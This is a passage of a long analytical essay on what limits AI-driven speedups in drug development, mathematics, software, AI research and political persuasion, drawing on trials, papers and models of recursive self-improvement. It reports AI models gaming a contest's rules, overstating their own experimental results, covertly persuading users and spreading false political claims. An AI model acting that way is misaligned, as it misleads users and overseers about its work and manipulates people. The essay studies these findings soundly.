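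In more recent figures for small biotechnology companies, Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that 75 percent of their AI-enabled drugs passed Phase I in the latest three-year period, a substantially higher rate than for similar companies' other drugs. The two groups had about the same success rate in Phase II, and too few drugs had finished Phase III to compare. Roland calls the group of AI-enabled drugs relatively small.

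This pattern makes sense if AI is better at chemistry than at biology. Phase I depends mostly on whether the molecule is safe and reaches the right parts of the body, while Phase II depends on whether acting on the target helps the patient. The Phase I gain could still be valuable. As Roland points out, if AI merely helped weak drugs through Phase I, more of them should have failed in Phase II. If Phase I success rose from 50 to 75 percent and later rates stayed the same, companies would get 50 percent more approvals from the drugs they put into trials.

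But the comparison may make AI look better than it is. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* warns that companies apply the label "AI-discovered" loosely and that many of the early results came from the companies themselves. There have also been clear failures. *AI in Drug Discovery* lists disappointing results for a drug from Recursion, a program that Exscientia stopped, and job cuts at BenevolentAI after trouble with its lead drug.

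Rentosertib's Phase IIa result is encouraging but uncertain. The trial mainly tested safety, and side effects were about as common in every group. The 18 patients on the highest daily dose, taken once a day, gained an average of 98 milliliters of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while the 17 on placebo lost 20. The 95 percent confidence intervals are wide, from 11 to 186 for the drug and from −116 to 76 for the placebo. The implied difference between the groups is 119 milliliters, with an interval from slightly below zero to about 245. Insilico tested three dosing schedules, and the best of several noisy results usually looks better than it really is.

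Those ranges imply a standard deviation of about 180 milliliters. If the drug's true effect is 119 milliliters, the sample-size formula gives about 50 patients per group, nearly three times as many as the 12-week trial had. Insilico Medicine (2026) plans to enroll 320 people in Phase III. If they are split evenly between drug and placebo, that trial could reliably detect an effect of about 65 milliliters, though patients' results will probably vary more over a year than over 12 weeks.

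### The case for a compressed century

Amodei predicts that powerful AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. He expects AI to do everything a biologist does, including inventing new methods and deciding which experiments to run. He also argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need a lot of data to detect any effect.

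The sample-size formula supports this last point, and daraxonrasib is a good example. It acts on RAS, a family of proteins that drug designers had struggled to target for about forty years. An AI that found such a drug sooner would have avoided most of the search, and the drug would still have needed only a short trial. But *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* credits the breakthroughs against RAS to experiments and structural work supported by older kinds of computing. It is also unclear how many diseases have a single target that matters as much as RAS does in pancreatic cancer.

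Better surrogate measures could also speed up feedback, because researchers can observe them sooner than the outcome they care about. The rentosertib trials already use one, measuring lung capacity instead of waiting for deaths. But surrogates are less reliable, sometimes with terrible results. In the late 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, reasonably expecting this to save lives. A large trial then found that two of the drugs increased deaths. AI could search for better surrogates among thousands of blood proteins, but researchers can confirm one only by following patients long enough to see the final outcome.

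Simulation could in theory remove some of the waiting. Researchers are developing chips with living human cells that mimic organs, and "digital twins", computer models of individual patients. Scannell objects that a model needs training data that resemble the problem it has to solve, and that for poorly treated diseases "the data are lousy". *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* cites estimates that other laboratories cannot reproduce 75 to 90 percent of preclinical results from leading journals.

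Scannell expected AI to have a modest effect in the near term because it had progressed most in chemistry, which rarely held drugs back. That prediction was about systems that find patterns in existing data. An AI that designs and runs its own experiments could produce better data, so Scannell's argument is weaker against the kind of AI Amodei has in mind. Scannell would presumably reply that good biological data are expensive and slow to collect, even for a very intelligent AI.

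Amodei's timetable also depends on how many steps have to happen in order. Suppose each generation of treatments takes ten years and builds on what researchers learned from the last one in patients. Fitting a century's ten generations into a decade would leave one year for each. That might be possible where a reliable surrogate changes within weeks. It looks very unlikely for Alzheimer's disease, unless AI can skip most of the generations by getting the biology right at the first or second attempt.

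### Which limits could change?

Insilico's plan for rentosertib covers 48 months from the first Phase III patient to approval.

| Step | Months | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolling 320 patients | 26 | Money, organization and willing patients |
| Treating the last patient | 12 | Biology, and rules about how much evidence is enough |
| Analyzing the results | 1 | Work that AI could speed up |
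| Preparing the application | 3 | Work that AI could speed up |
| Regulatory review | 6 | Rules and staff |

Finding patients takes most of the time. The company expects to need about 50 hospitals and clinics, so each needs to enroll only about one patient every four months. With four times as many sites, enrollment could in principle take six or seven months. That would save about 20 months, roughly what Insilico's AI saved during design. The limit here is mainly money, since the company says more than three million people have the disease. For a rare disease, the limit can instead be the number of patients.

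Trials can also use patients more efficiently. Testing five drugs takes ten groups of patients if each drug has its own placebo group, but only six if the drugs share one. Adaptive trials change course as results come in, for example by dropping a dose that isn't working. During the pandemic, Britain's RECOVERY trial combined both ideas with very simple paperwork. It enrolled its first patient in March 2020 and found by June that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives. It could move that fast partly because it counted deaths within 28 days. The same design would take longer to show whether a drug slows lung scarring, because the scarring itself develops slowly.

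These reforms raise the cap for everyone, including drug designers who don't use AI. They would also make AI more valuable, because cheap AI design produces many more candidates than today's trials can test. Some rules protect patients, though, and regulators could drop those only by accepting more harm. For example, a sponsor that shortens a one-year trial to three months loses evidence about side effects that take longer to appear.

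Better tests have a different financial problem. Scannell argues that a company that builds a better laboratory model of a disease captures little of its value. Once an early trial proves that the new target works, competitors can design their own molecules for it without paying for the model. Companies can patent molecules, so they invest too much in chemistry and too little in finding out which chemistry helps patients. An AI company might keep its model secret, as Renaissance does with Medallion's methods, but it can't hide the target once it publishes the results. Governments could pay for better disease models, and the table of correlations suggests that even modest improvements would be worth a lot.

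The biological part of the delay is harder to shorten. Zhavoronkov hopes that drugs acting on TNIK will eventually work against aging itself. Anyone who tests that idea will have to wait for the volunteers to grow old, unless researchers first find a surrogate measure that reliably predicts how long people stay healthy.

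## Mathematics, software and AI research: where feedback is faster

Insilico expects to wait until 2030 to learn whether regulators will approve rentosertib, while a mathematician who has written a proof in a formal language such as Lean can learn within minutes whether it is correct. Every step has to follow from earlier steps by fixed rules, and a program checks each one. Checking takes little computing power and is extremely reliable. It also needs no counterparty, because a proof's correctness doesn't depend on anyone buying or liking it.

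### Mathematics

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow could "blow up", or reach infinite speed in a finite time. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?* that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours.

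The agents worked for a total of 880,000 hours, or about 100 years. Many agents can try different approaches at the same time, and the checker catches their mistakes without taking up a mathematician's time. A drug company, by contrast, can't split one patient's year of treatment among a hundred patients.

The agents may have started from a human idea. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, people supplied some of the most valuable thinking, though the agents still had to turn it into a proof.

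In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in the blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The question had been open since the late 1970s. The theorem concerns the permanent, a number calculated from a square table of numbers. The number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size, and no amount of intelligence can find a shortcut around this limit.

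Even in mathematics, some feedback is slow. A proof checker confirms that a step is valid, but an agent can write a thousand valid steps without getting closer to a proof. Someone also has to make sure the formal statement means what mathematicians intended.

### Questions, readers and uses

Navier–Stokes was an easy problem to choose because the Clay Mathematics Institute had put it on a list of seven problems in 2000, each with a precise statement and a $1 million prize. Most research starts without such a list. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analyzed more than half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists. The scientists often asked the AI to propose broad directions, but they typically supplied the specific research question and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it. They may have done so out of habit or because they didn't trust the AI,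 so this is only weak evidence that AI chooses questions badly.

Mathematicians who only want to know whether a statement is true can stop once the checker accepts the proof, but someone has to read the proof to learn why it is true. Human understanding is therefore more tightly limited than the production of correct proofs, because the number of people who can follow a new proof about fluid flow does not grow when a company rents more computers.

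Putting a result to practical use can also take much longer than proving it. The researcher Sophie Huiberts reported in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that OpenAI released an AI-generated method for linear programming, the mathematics behind many schedules and delivery routes, in November 2026. The number of arithmetic steps the method needs doesn't depend on how many digits the numbers in the problem have, which settles a famous theoretical question. But a method with better theoretical guarantees can still be slower on ordinary problems than the software airlines and factories already use, which programmers have spent decades tuning.

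Whoever proves a theorem may earn little from it directly, because anyone can use it once it is published. The $1 million prize for Navier–Stokes is less than a fifth of what the average hedge fund in Ardia and Barras's sample added in a year. An AI company can gain far more from the publicity, but that income again depends on customers.

### Software

A programmer can run automated tests in seconds, but the tests cover only the requirements that somebody thought to write down. SWE-bench tests whether AI can fix real problems in open-source software. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, cites a finding that the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. Working code can still be hard to read or change.

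Writing code is also only part of an engineer's job. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a report by Anthropic staff that the amount of code each engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, points out that the rest of the job can limit the gain from faster coding. If each line still needs as much planning and review as before, engineers who used to spend half their time coding can at most double their output, like the two-person research group.

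Output could rise eightfold on those terms only if coding had taken seven-eighths of the engineers' time. It seems more likely that they now spend less time on each line, or add code that was not worth writing before. Either way, the value of the code they produce has probably risen much less than eightfold.

Office work has similar gaps. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested AI on regular tasks at the research group Epoch AI, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Graded by the standards they expect of people, the best models scored 65 percent on average. Ordinary benchmarks tend to make AI look more capable because they favor tasks that are easy to grade.

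Users take even longer to adopt new software. A company that buys a better accounting program has to move its records, retrain its staff and find out what the program breaks, no matter how quickly an AI wrote it.

### AI research: cheap ideas and expensive tests

AI researchers can write down an idea and program it quickly, but they often have to train a model to find out whether it works. According to one estimate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, OpenAI used 90 percent of its research and development computing power in 2024 for experiments and 10 percent for the final training of models it released.

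Some experiments are small and fast. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train an image-recognition network to 94 percent accuracy on a single chip as quickly as possible. Claude Fable 5 did best at this and, as the title suggests, at "specification gaming", or exploiting loopholes in the rules. Fast feedback is much less useful when it rewards exploiting loopholes instead of doing the intended task.

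Results from small experiments may not carry over to large models either. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* discusses an estimate by Gundlach and colleagues that better algorithms reduced the computing needed for the main stage of training by a factor of 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 at the largest scale. Some of the most valuable ideas therefore show their full benefit only in expensive runs. In the extreme case, better algorithms would stop helping until developers had more chips to train on.

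### Can thinking replace computing power?

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily researchers can replace computing power. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As chips improved, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and Whitfill and Wu examined how strongly the firms responded by using more computing per employee.

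Their first model estimates

ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + constant

where K is the computing power used for research, H is the number of employees, w is the wage and r is the price of computing. The elasticity of substitution, σ, came out at 2.58. When computing became 1 percent cheaper relative to labor, firms used about 2.6 percent more of it per employee. On this estimate the two inputs replace each other easily, so a flood of AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips.

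The second model allows for the growing size of the best AI systems. An experiment that was large for 2016 would have taught researchers little about the latest systems in 2024. Whitfill and Wu therefore measured computing by the number of experiments it could support at close to the size of the firm's largest AI systems, and the elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

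The same history can produce both answers. Suppose the price of computing falls by 90%, the largest models need 100 times as much computing, and a firm keeps the same staff at the same wages and runs as many full-sized experiments as before.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers use | Units of computing | Full-sized experiments |
| Change in its price | Falls to a tenth | Rises tenfold |
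| Change in the amount used | Rises 100-fold | None |
| Implied elasticity | 2 | 0 |

In the first model, the firm bought far more of an input that got cheaper. In the second, it paid ten times as much for experiments it had to run. Which model is right depends on whether researchers needed the larger experiments or ran them because they could afford to.

The data can't settle this because Whitfill and Wu did not know how much computing each firm used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the firm used for training. This makes the number of full-sized experiments, the focus of the second model, the same for every firm in every year. They acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed. The 2024 estimate for OpenAI mentioned above, in which experiments used nine times as much computing as final training runs, is also far from one-third,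 though the two figures may be based on different definitions of research.

The first model also has weaknesses. Its elasticity falls to 0.89, below the dividing line of one, when the price of computing is calculated another way. Adding the size of the largest models to the equation completely changed the result, which should not have happened if the model were correct. Whitfill and Wu's second model therefore fits their description of AI research better, but it relies on poorer data.

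An AI could also get around the cap in the second model by continually getting better at predicting full-sized results from small experiments. If an experiment a thousandth of the size is enough to predict the result, the same chips can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. A fixed ability to do this does not remove the bottleneck, but continued improvement could keep increasing the number of useful experiments without new chips.

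### Ideas get harder to find

Research also slows down as the easiest discoveries run out. AI developers have already removed duplicated text from their training data and corrected the balance between the size of a model and the amount of data they train it on. They can't make those gains again. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses a standard formula for this effect:

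g = δR^λ/A^β

Here g is the growth rate of technology, R is research effort, A is the level of technology, and δ is a constant that sets the scale. If λ is below one, researchers working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work. If β is above zero, ideas get harder to find as technology improves. With λ = 1 and β = ½, for example, a field has to double its research effort each time technology improves fourfold to keep growing at the same rate.

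Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that by the 2010s the semiconductor industry needed more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s to keep doubling chip density at the same pace.

This drag is separate from a weak link. It would remain even if every scientist had a free laboratory, and a slow laboratory can hold up a field that is full of easy ideas. Mathematics has few weak links, but AI's progress there may also slow after it solves the open problems within reach.

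### When would AI research speed itself up?

Better AI could in principle overcome this drag by supplying more and better researchers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives a way to estimate whether this effect is strong enough for progress to keep accelerating without more chips or people.

Algorithmic efficiency doubles when developers can train an equally good model with half the computing. Efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the paper assumes that tripling research effort triples efficiency. Tripling efficiency adds about seven points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. For progress to sustain itself, those seven points must in turn triple research effort, which requires each point to raise research productivity by about 15 percent.

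Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Around that time, studies had not shown that AI made engineers more productive. By April 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain, which is very likely an overestimate, according to the paper. That gain works out to 9 percent per point, so AI was below the threshold on average. To reach it, engineers would have had to become roughly ten times as productive.

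The threshold depends heavily on the first assumption. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists one estimate in which efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, below the reported gain of 9 percent. But research effort may also have grown faster than the calculation assumes, which would mean a lower return on effort and a higher threshold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing that runs internal coding agents rose 100-fold in six months. The gain per point has probably increased too, so an average since early 2025 may understate the gain from the newest models.

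As AI improves, the process could be weakened by shortages of experiments, high-quality data, chips for training or running AI, or people's judgment about what to try. Some gains also have low limits. For example, if a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, perfect programming can only double its speed.

### Two conditions for an explosion

Tadepalli objects to treating all research effort as interchangeable. If it were, enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore divides AI progress into capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, which is how much work a given amount of computing produces on those tasks.

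Efficiency and capability both have to improve fast enough for progress to keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and staff. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks extremely quickly, but progress is held up until people finish theirs. If only capability improves, a fixed number of AI workers have to cover more and more tasks.

The test for efficiency is how many times it doubles when total research effort doubles, and the threshold is one. Efficiency has grown at a continuous rate of about 0.92 a year and research staff at 0.86, so Tadepalli's estimate is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07.

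Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has a complete list of research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's measurements of the longest tasks that AI can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. This length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work that still needs people, and that better software accounts for 46 percent of the growth. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.61, the return on capability is 3.45, again compared with a threshold of one.

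The 60 percent estimate comes from the lengths of 96 tasks that METR chose for its tests, and the tasks in a real research project may be very different. This matters less because efficiency is probably the tighter constraint. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs, and efficiency had the lower return in 80 percent of them.

Both conditions held in 49 percent of the simulations. Tadepalli says this is not the probability of an explosion, because the input ranges only span the published estimates. The model may overstate the chance of an explosion because it leaves out computing for experiments, the focus of Whitfill and Wu's second model. But it may also understate the chance, because it rules out full automation and counts an AI with better judgment than any human researcher only as more efficient.

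How far the return on efficiency, r, is from the threshold matters, as well as which side it is on. If efficiency is the only constraint, research effort grows in proportion to it, and AI researchers never duplicate each other's work, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The lowest and highest values below are the ends of Tadepalli's 95 percent range.

| Return on efficiency, r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last |
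|---|---|
| 0.45 | 2.3 times as long |
| 0.8 | 19% longer |
| 1 | The same |
| 1.07 | 4% shorter |
| 2.52 | 34% shorter |

The term "explosion" covers both 1.07 and 2.52, but at 1.07 progress accelerates only gently. If the first doubling took nine months, the pace of progress would take about eight years to double. At 2.52, it would double in less than two years and then keep accelerating very quickly.

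### How AI research has gone so far

The best direct evidence comes from inside Anthropic. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR (2026) estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The assessment took 11 weeks and drew on internal data and about 15 interviews. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports that this estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI.

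Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The estimate also relies largely on tasks with clear answers, where AI should improve fastest.

If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI alone has made progress about 1.8 times as fast. That effect is large but compatible with a fairly low cap. In Benjamin Jones's model with an elasticity of one-half, AI can speed up progress at most fourfold, even if it never touches half of the research budget. METR's finding of no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year is more informative. But the world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, so Anthropic has not yet had to find out how far better thinking can replace chips.

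AI has done worse at inventing methods from scratch. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked models to discover a training technique as good as one in a recent paper the models had never seen. In the human researchers' technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and their write-ups overstated their results.

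The test covers only one invention, and the comparison is demanding because the human method was a published success. Many human teams with the same budget would presumably also have failed to match it. In other experiments by the AI company Prime Intellect, no model produced a fundamentally new method either, but the models differed greatly in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how well they interpreted noisy results. This suggests that better thinking can get more out of the same computing, at least in small experiments.

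Scientists in other fields report a similar shift of work towards testing. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in Britain and America, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk. We would expect this if experiments were a weak link and AI made hypotheses easier to produce without making experiments faster.

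A growing backlog doesn't mean science has slowed down. A scientist with 50 untested ideas can pick a better one than a scientist with five, if there is a way to tell good ideas from bad ones. The survey also records only what scientists believe has happened. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Codreanu says discovery is still limited by tasks that AI may not yet do well.

Reed expects this to limit AI itself. Developers can measure progress in coding and mathematics inside a data center, but most other skills need practice in the world, and for many of them the necessary data do not exist yet. An AI that improved only against its own tests might therefore keep scoring higher without becoming much better at running a company. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers such a narrow acceleration plausible, but notes that AI researchers might discover a way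 for models to learn from very little experience, which would spread the gains to other skills. Reed doubts researchers could recognize such a method without a wide range of real problems to try it on. For example, nobody can fully test whether a new model is better at winning elections until real voters have responded to it.

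## Persuasion and the limits set by the audience

A proof checker checks every line it receives, but a voter can delete a campaign's message unopened. Persuasion needs a counterparty who is willing to listen, and most listeners have little time, opinions of their own and other people to ask. The effect of a campaign is roughly

Total change = N × e × d × s

where N is the number of people the campaign reaches, e is the share who engage with it, d is the share of those people who change their minds, and s is the share of the changes that last until they matter. Doubling any factor doubles the total, so none of them is a weak link in the strict sense. But better arguments mainly raise d, which can't exceed one.

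### How many votes could a chatbot win?

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) gives values for all four factors. The researchers recruited 5,198 people through Prolific, a site that pays volunteers to take part in research. Some talked to a chatbot that argued for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college tuition that states charge their residents. Others watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case, or an unrelated video. The chatbot and the teacher each raised support by about 13 percentage points at first, and about 5 points of that remained five weeks later. So d is about 0.13 and s is about 0.38.

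They then ran Meta advertisements offering people $1 to talk to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 users who saw the offer, 73 sent at least two messages, so e was 0.9 percent. If the same advertisement reached 130 million American adults, it would produce about 1.15 million conversations and 57,000 lasting votes. The table shows the effect of changing one or two factors at a time.

| Assumption | Lasting votes |
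|---|---|
| Measured values | 57,000 |
| The chatbot persuades twice as many people | 115,000 |
| The chatbot persuades everyone who talks to it | 440,000 |
| It persuades everyone, and nobody changes back | 1.15 million |
| Measured persuasion, but 10 percent of people talk to it | 650,000 |

A perfect persuader would win at most 20 times as many votes, because 99 percent of the people who saw the offer never had the conversation. More money would not help much either. At the prices Chen and colleagues paid, reaching all 130 million adults would cost about $4 million, a small sum for a national campaign, which would then run out of people willing to talk, much as a fund runs out of good trades.

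A cleverer AI could also write a more tempting advertisement, which would raise e. There is more room for improvement there. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while the best messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones.

### Is AI cheaper than advertising?

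Chen and colleagues estimate that a lasting vote costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with online video advertisements. This ranking depends on how much of an advertisement's effect in a survey, where participants have to watch it, would survive at home, where people can look away. The researchers asked 12 academics and campaign professionals to estimate that share and used the lowest answer, 1 percent. At the median answer, 14 percent, a vote won by advertising would cost about $7.

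The cost estimates apply no discount to the chatbot's effect, although the transcripts suggested that Prolific volunteers engaged more than people who came through Meta. The estimates therefore don't establish that AI is cheaper.

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 49 field experiments on methods such as mail, phone calls and visits, and found that their average effect on which candidate people chose in a general election was zero. Some early contact changed minds when researchers measured the effect immediately, but the effect faded before election day. By then most voters know which party each candidate belongs to and have heard from both sides, so one more message changes little.

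### Trials with voters and conspiracy believers

Conversations with AI have shifted voters' support for candidates, at least among people who agreed to have them. In Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, participants talked to an AI that argued for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American election or the 2025 Canadian or Polish elections. In the American trial, about six minutes of conversation moved support by nearly four points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of the shift remained weeks later, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*.

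The AIs changed stated votes less in America than in Canada and Poland. Americans who had talked to the pro-Harris AI were 3 points more likely to say they would vote for Kamala Harris than those who had talked to the pro-Trump one. The equivalent gaps in Canada and Poland were between 6 and 10 points. Existing intentions also limited the effect on turnout, because the median American participant already claimed to be 100 percent certain to vote. Among supporters who were less than certain, talking to their own candidate's AI instead of the rival's raised the stated likelihood of voting by 4 or 5 points, compared with less than one point among those who were certain.

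These are survey answers, and participants knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). The answers are better evidence about d than about what would happen in an election.

Strong prior beliefs do not always prevent persuasion. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories discuss their evidence with GPT-4 Turbo. Belief fell by about 20 percent, and the effect was still present two months later. *Science* has since issued an expression of concern (Phelan, *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*) because the public data contained errors and the researchers had not applied their screening rules consistently. The researchers told *Science* that the corrected results match the originals in direction, significance and size. *Science* was still evaluating those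 results when it issued the notice.

A separate team also found that chatbots reduced conspiracy beliefs about health (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026, *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*). Chatbots can also increase belief in conspiracies, as Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) showed in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, through experiments with 2,724 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory.

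### What makes an AI persuasive?

Bigger models write only slightly more persuasive messages. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) had 24 models write 720 messages on American political issues and tested them on 25,982 people. The largest models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. Their advantage seemed to come from writing coherently and staying on topic, so a model that can already do both has little to gain from being larger.

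Conversation leaves more room for improvement. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, assigned 76,977 British adults to talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. A conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear advantage for interaction, but the British trials were far larger. The British trials also measured the separate effects of several ways to make a model more persuasive.

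| Change to the AI | Extra shift, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing in the main stage of training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, of similar size but with different later training | 3.5 |
| Choosing each reply with a model trained to predict persuasion (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the AI to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Giving the AI personal information about the listener | 0.4 |

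The AI persuaded mostly by supplying a lot of information. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. The last row is surprising because many people expect AI to persuade by working out what will move each individual.

When the newer GPT-4o followed the instruction to use facts, only 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims, because telling another model to invent information did not make it significantly more persuasive.

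### Does persuasion have a ceiling?

If skilled people were already close to the limit of how far an audience can be persuaded, AI should not beat them by much. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 18,978 conversations. Ordinary people moved listeners by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9 and elite debaters by 8.3, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for weeks. AI moved listeners by about 14 points. Coaching from the AI raised the debaters' figure to 9.7, but that gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

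The AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a debater. It then made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its effect fell by 4 points. This suggests steeply diminishing returns, since tripling the number of claims had added only 4 points. The unrestricted AI wrote about 1,900 words per conversation, which take eight minutes to read at an ordinary 240 words a minute. Three times as many claims at the same density would take 24 minutes to read. A faster AI can't shorten the reading time, although a better one might choose more persuasive claims.

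There is little sign of a hard ceiling on d. Of the people who began opposed to the AI's position, 48 percent ended up supporting it. Progress may be slowing, though. The 2025 trials in Britain implied that the best combination of methods would move people by 15.9 points, and the newer models in the contest with debaters did not exceed that. The issues and participants differed, so this is weak evidence of a slowdown.

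Changing people's opinions also doesn't necessarily change what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that conversations full of information, which change opinions most, were less effective at getting people to act. AI can still get people to act with a different strategy. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and a chance to donate it to Save the Children, AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

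### Persuasion in ordinary use

A company that runs a popular assistant already has an audience, but its users mostly want to talk about topics other than the one it wants to persuade them about. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built an assistant and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of normal use, some participants got a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used the normal assistant for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about UBI.

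The eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about a monthly payment of $1,500, the stealth persuasion shifted answers by 1 percentage point, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and the open conversation shifted them by 21 points.

Lack of opportunity explains only part of this tenfold gap. The assistant raised UBI in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of participants never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics. Adjusting for participants who never heard the argument roughly doubles the effect, to 0.068. The remaining fivefold difference is presumably because the mentions were weak. Sentences about UBI totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

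A company could try harder to persuade users, but they would be more likely to notice. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball, and the episode quickly became news. Even Velez and colleagues' restrained version made users slightly more likely to think it biased and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

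The trial ended about five weeks before the American midterm elections of November 2026 and is the closest thing to a field test from that campaign. CBS News reported in *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) that campaigns experimented with AI text messages, sometimes to persuade voters. No randomized evidence has appeared yet on how those messages affected votes.

Voters also asked chatbots for advice. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reports that chatbots got facts about voting wrong and recommended candidates. Requests for voting advice seem to be rare. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for one week in September 2026, when about 0.5 percent of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting and about 0.01 percent asked for a voting recommendation. People who raise politics tend to follow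 it closely and have firm views. But someone who asks about an obscure local race may have no view, so a recommendation could matter much more.

### Can small effects add up?

Most experiments measure one conversation with a stranger, but people may use the same assistant for years. Suppose a conversation moves someone by 10 points and 40 percent of the effect remains after a month, roughly what the British trials found. If the person has one such conversation a month and each works as well as the first, the total effect approaches 10/(1 − 0.4), or about 17 points. With weekly conversations and the same rate of fading, it approaches 52 points.

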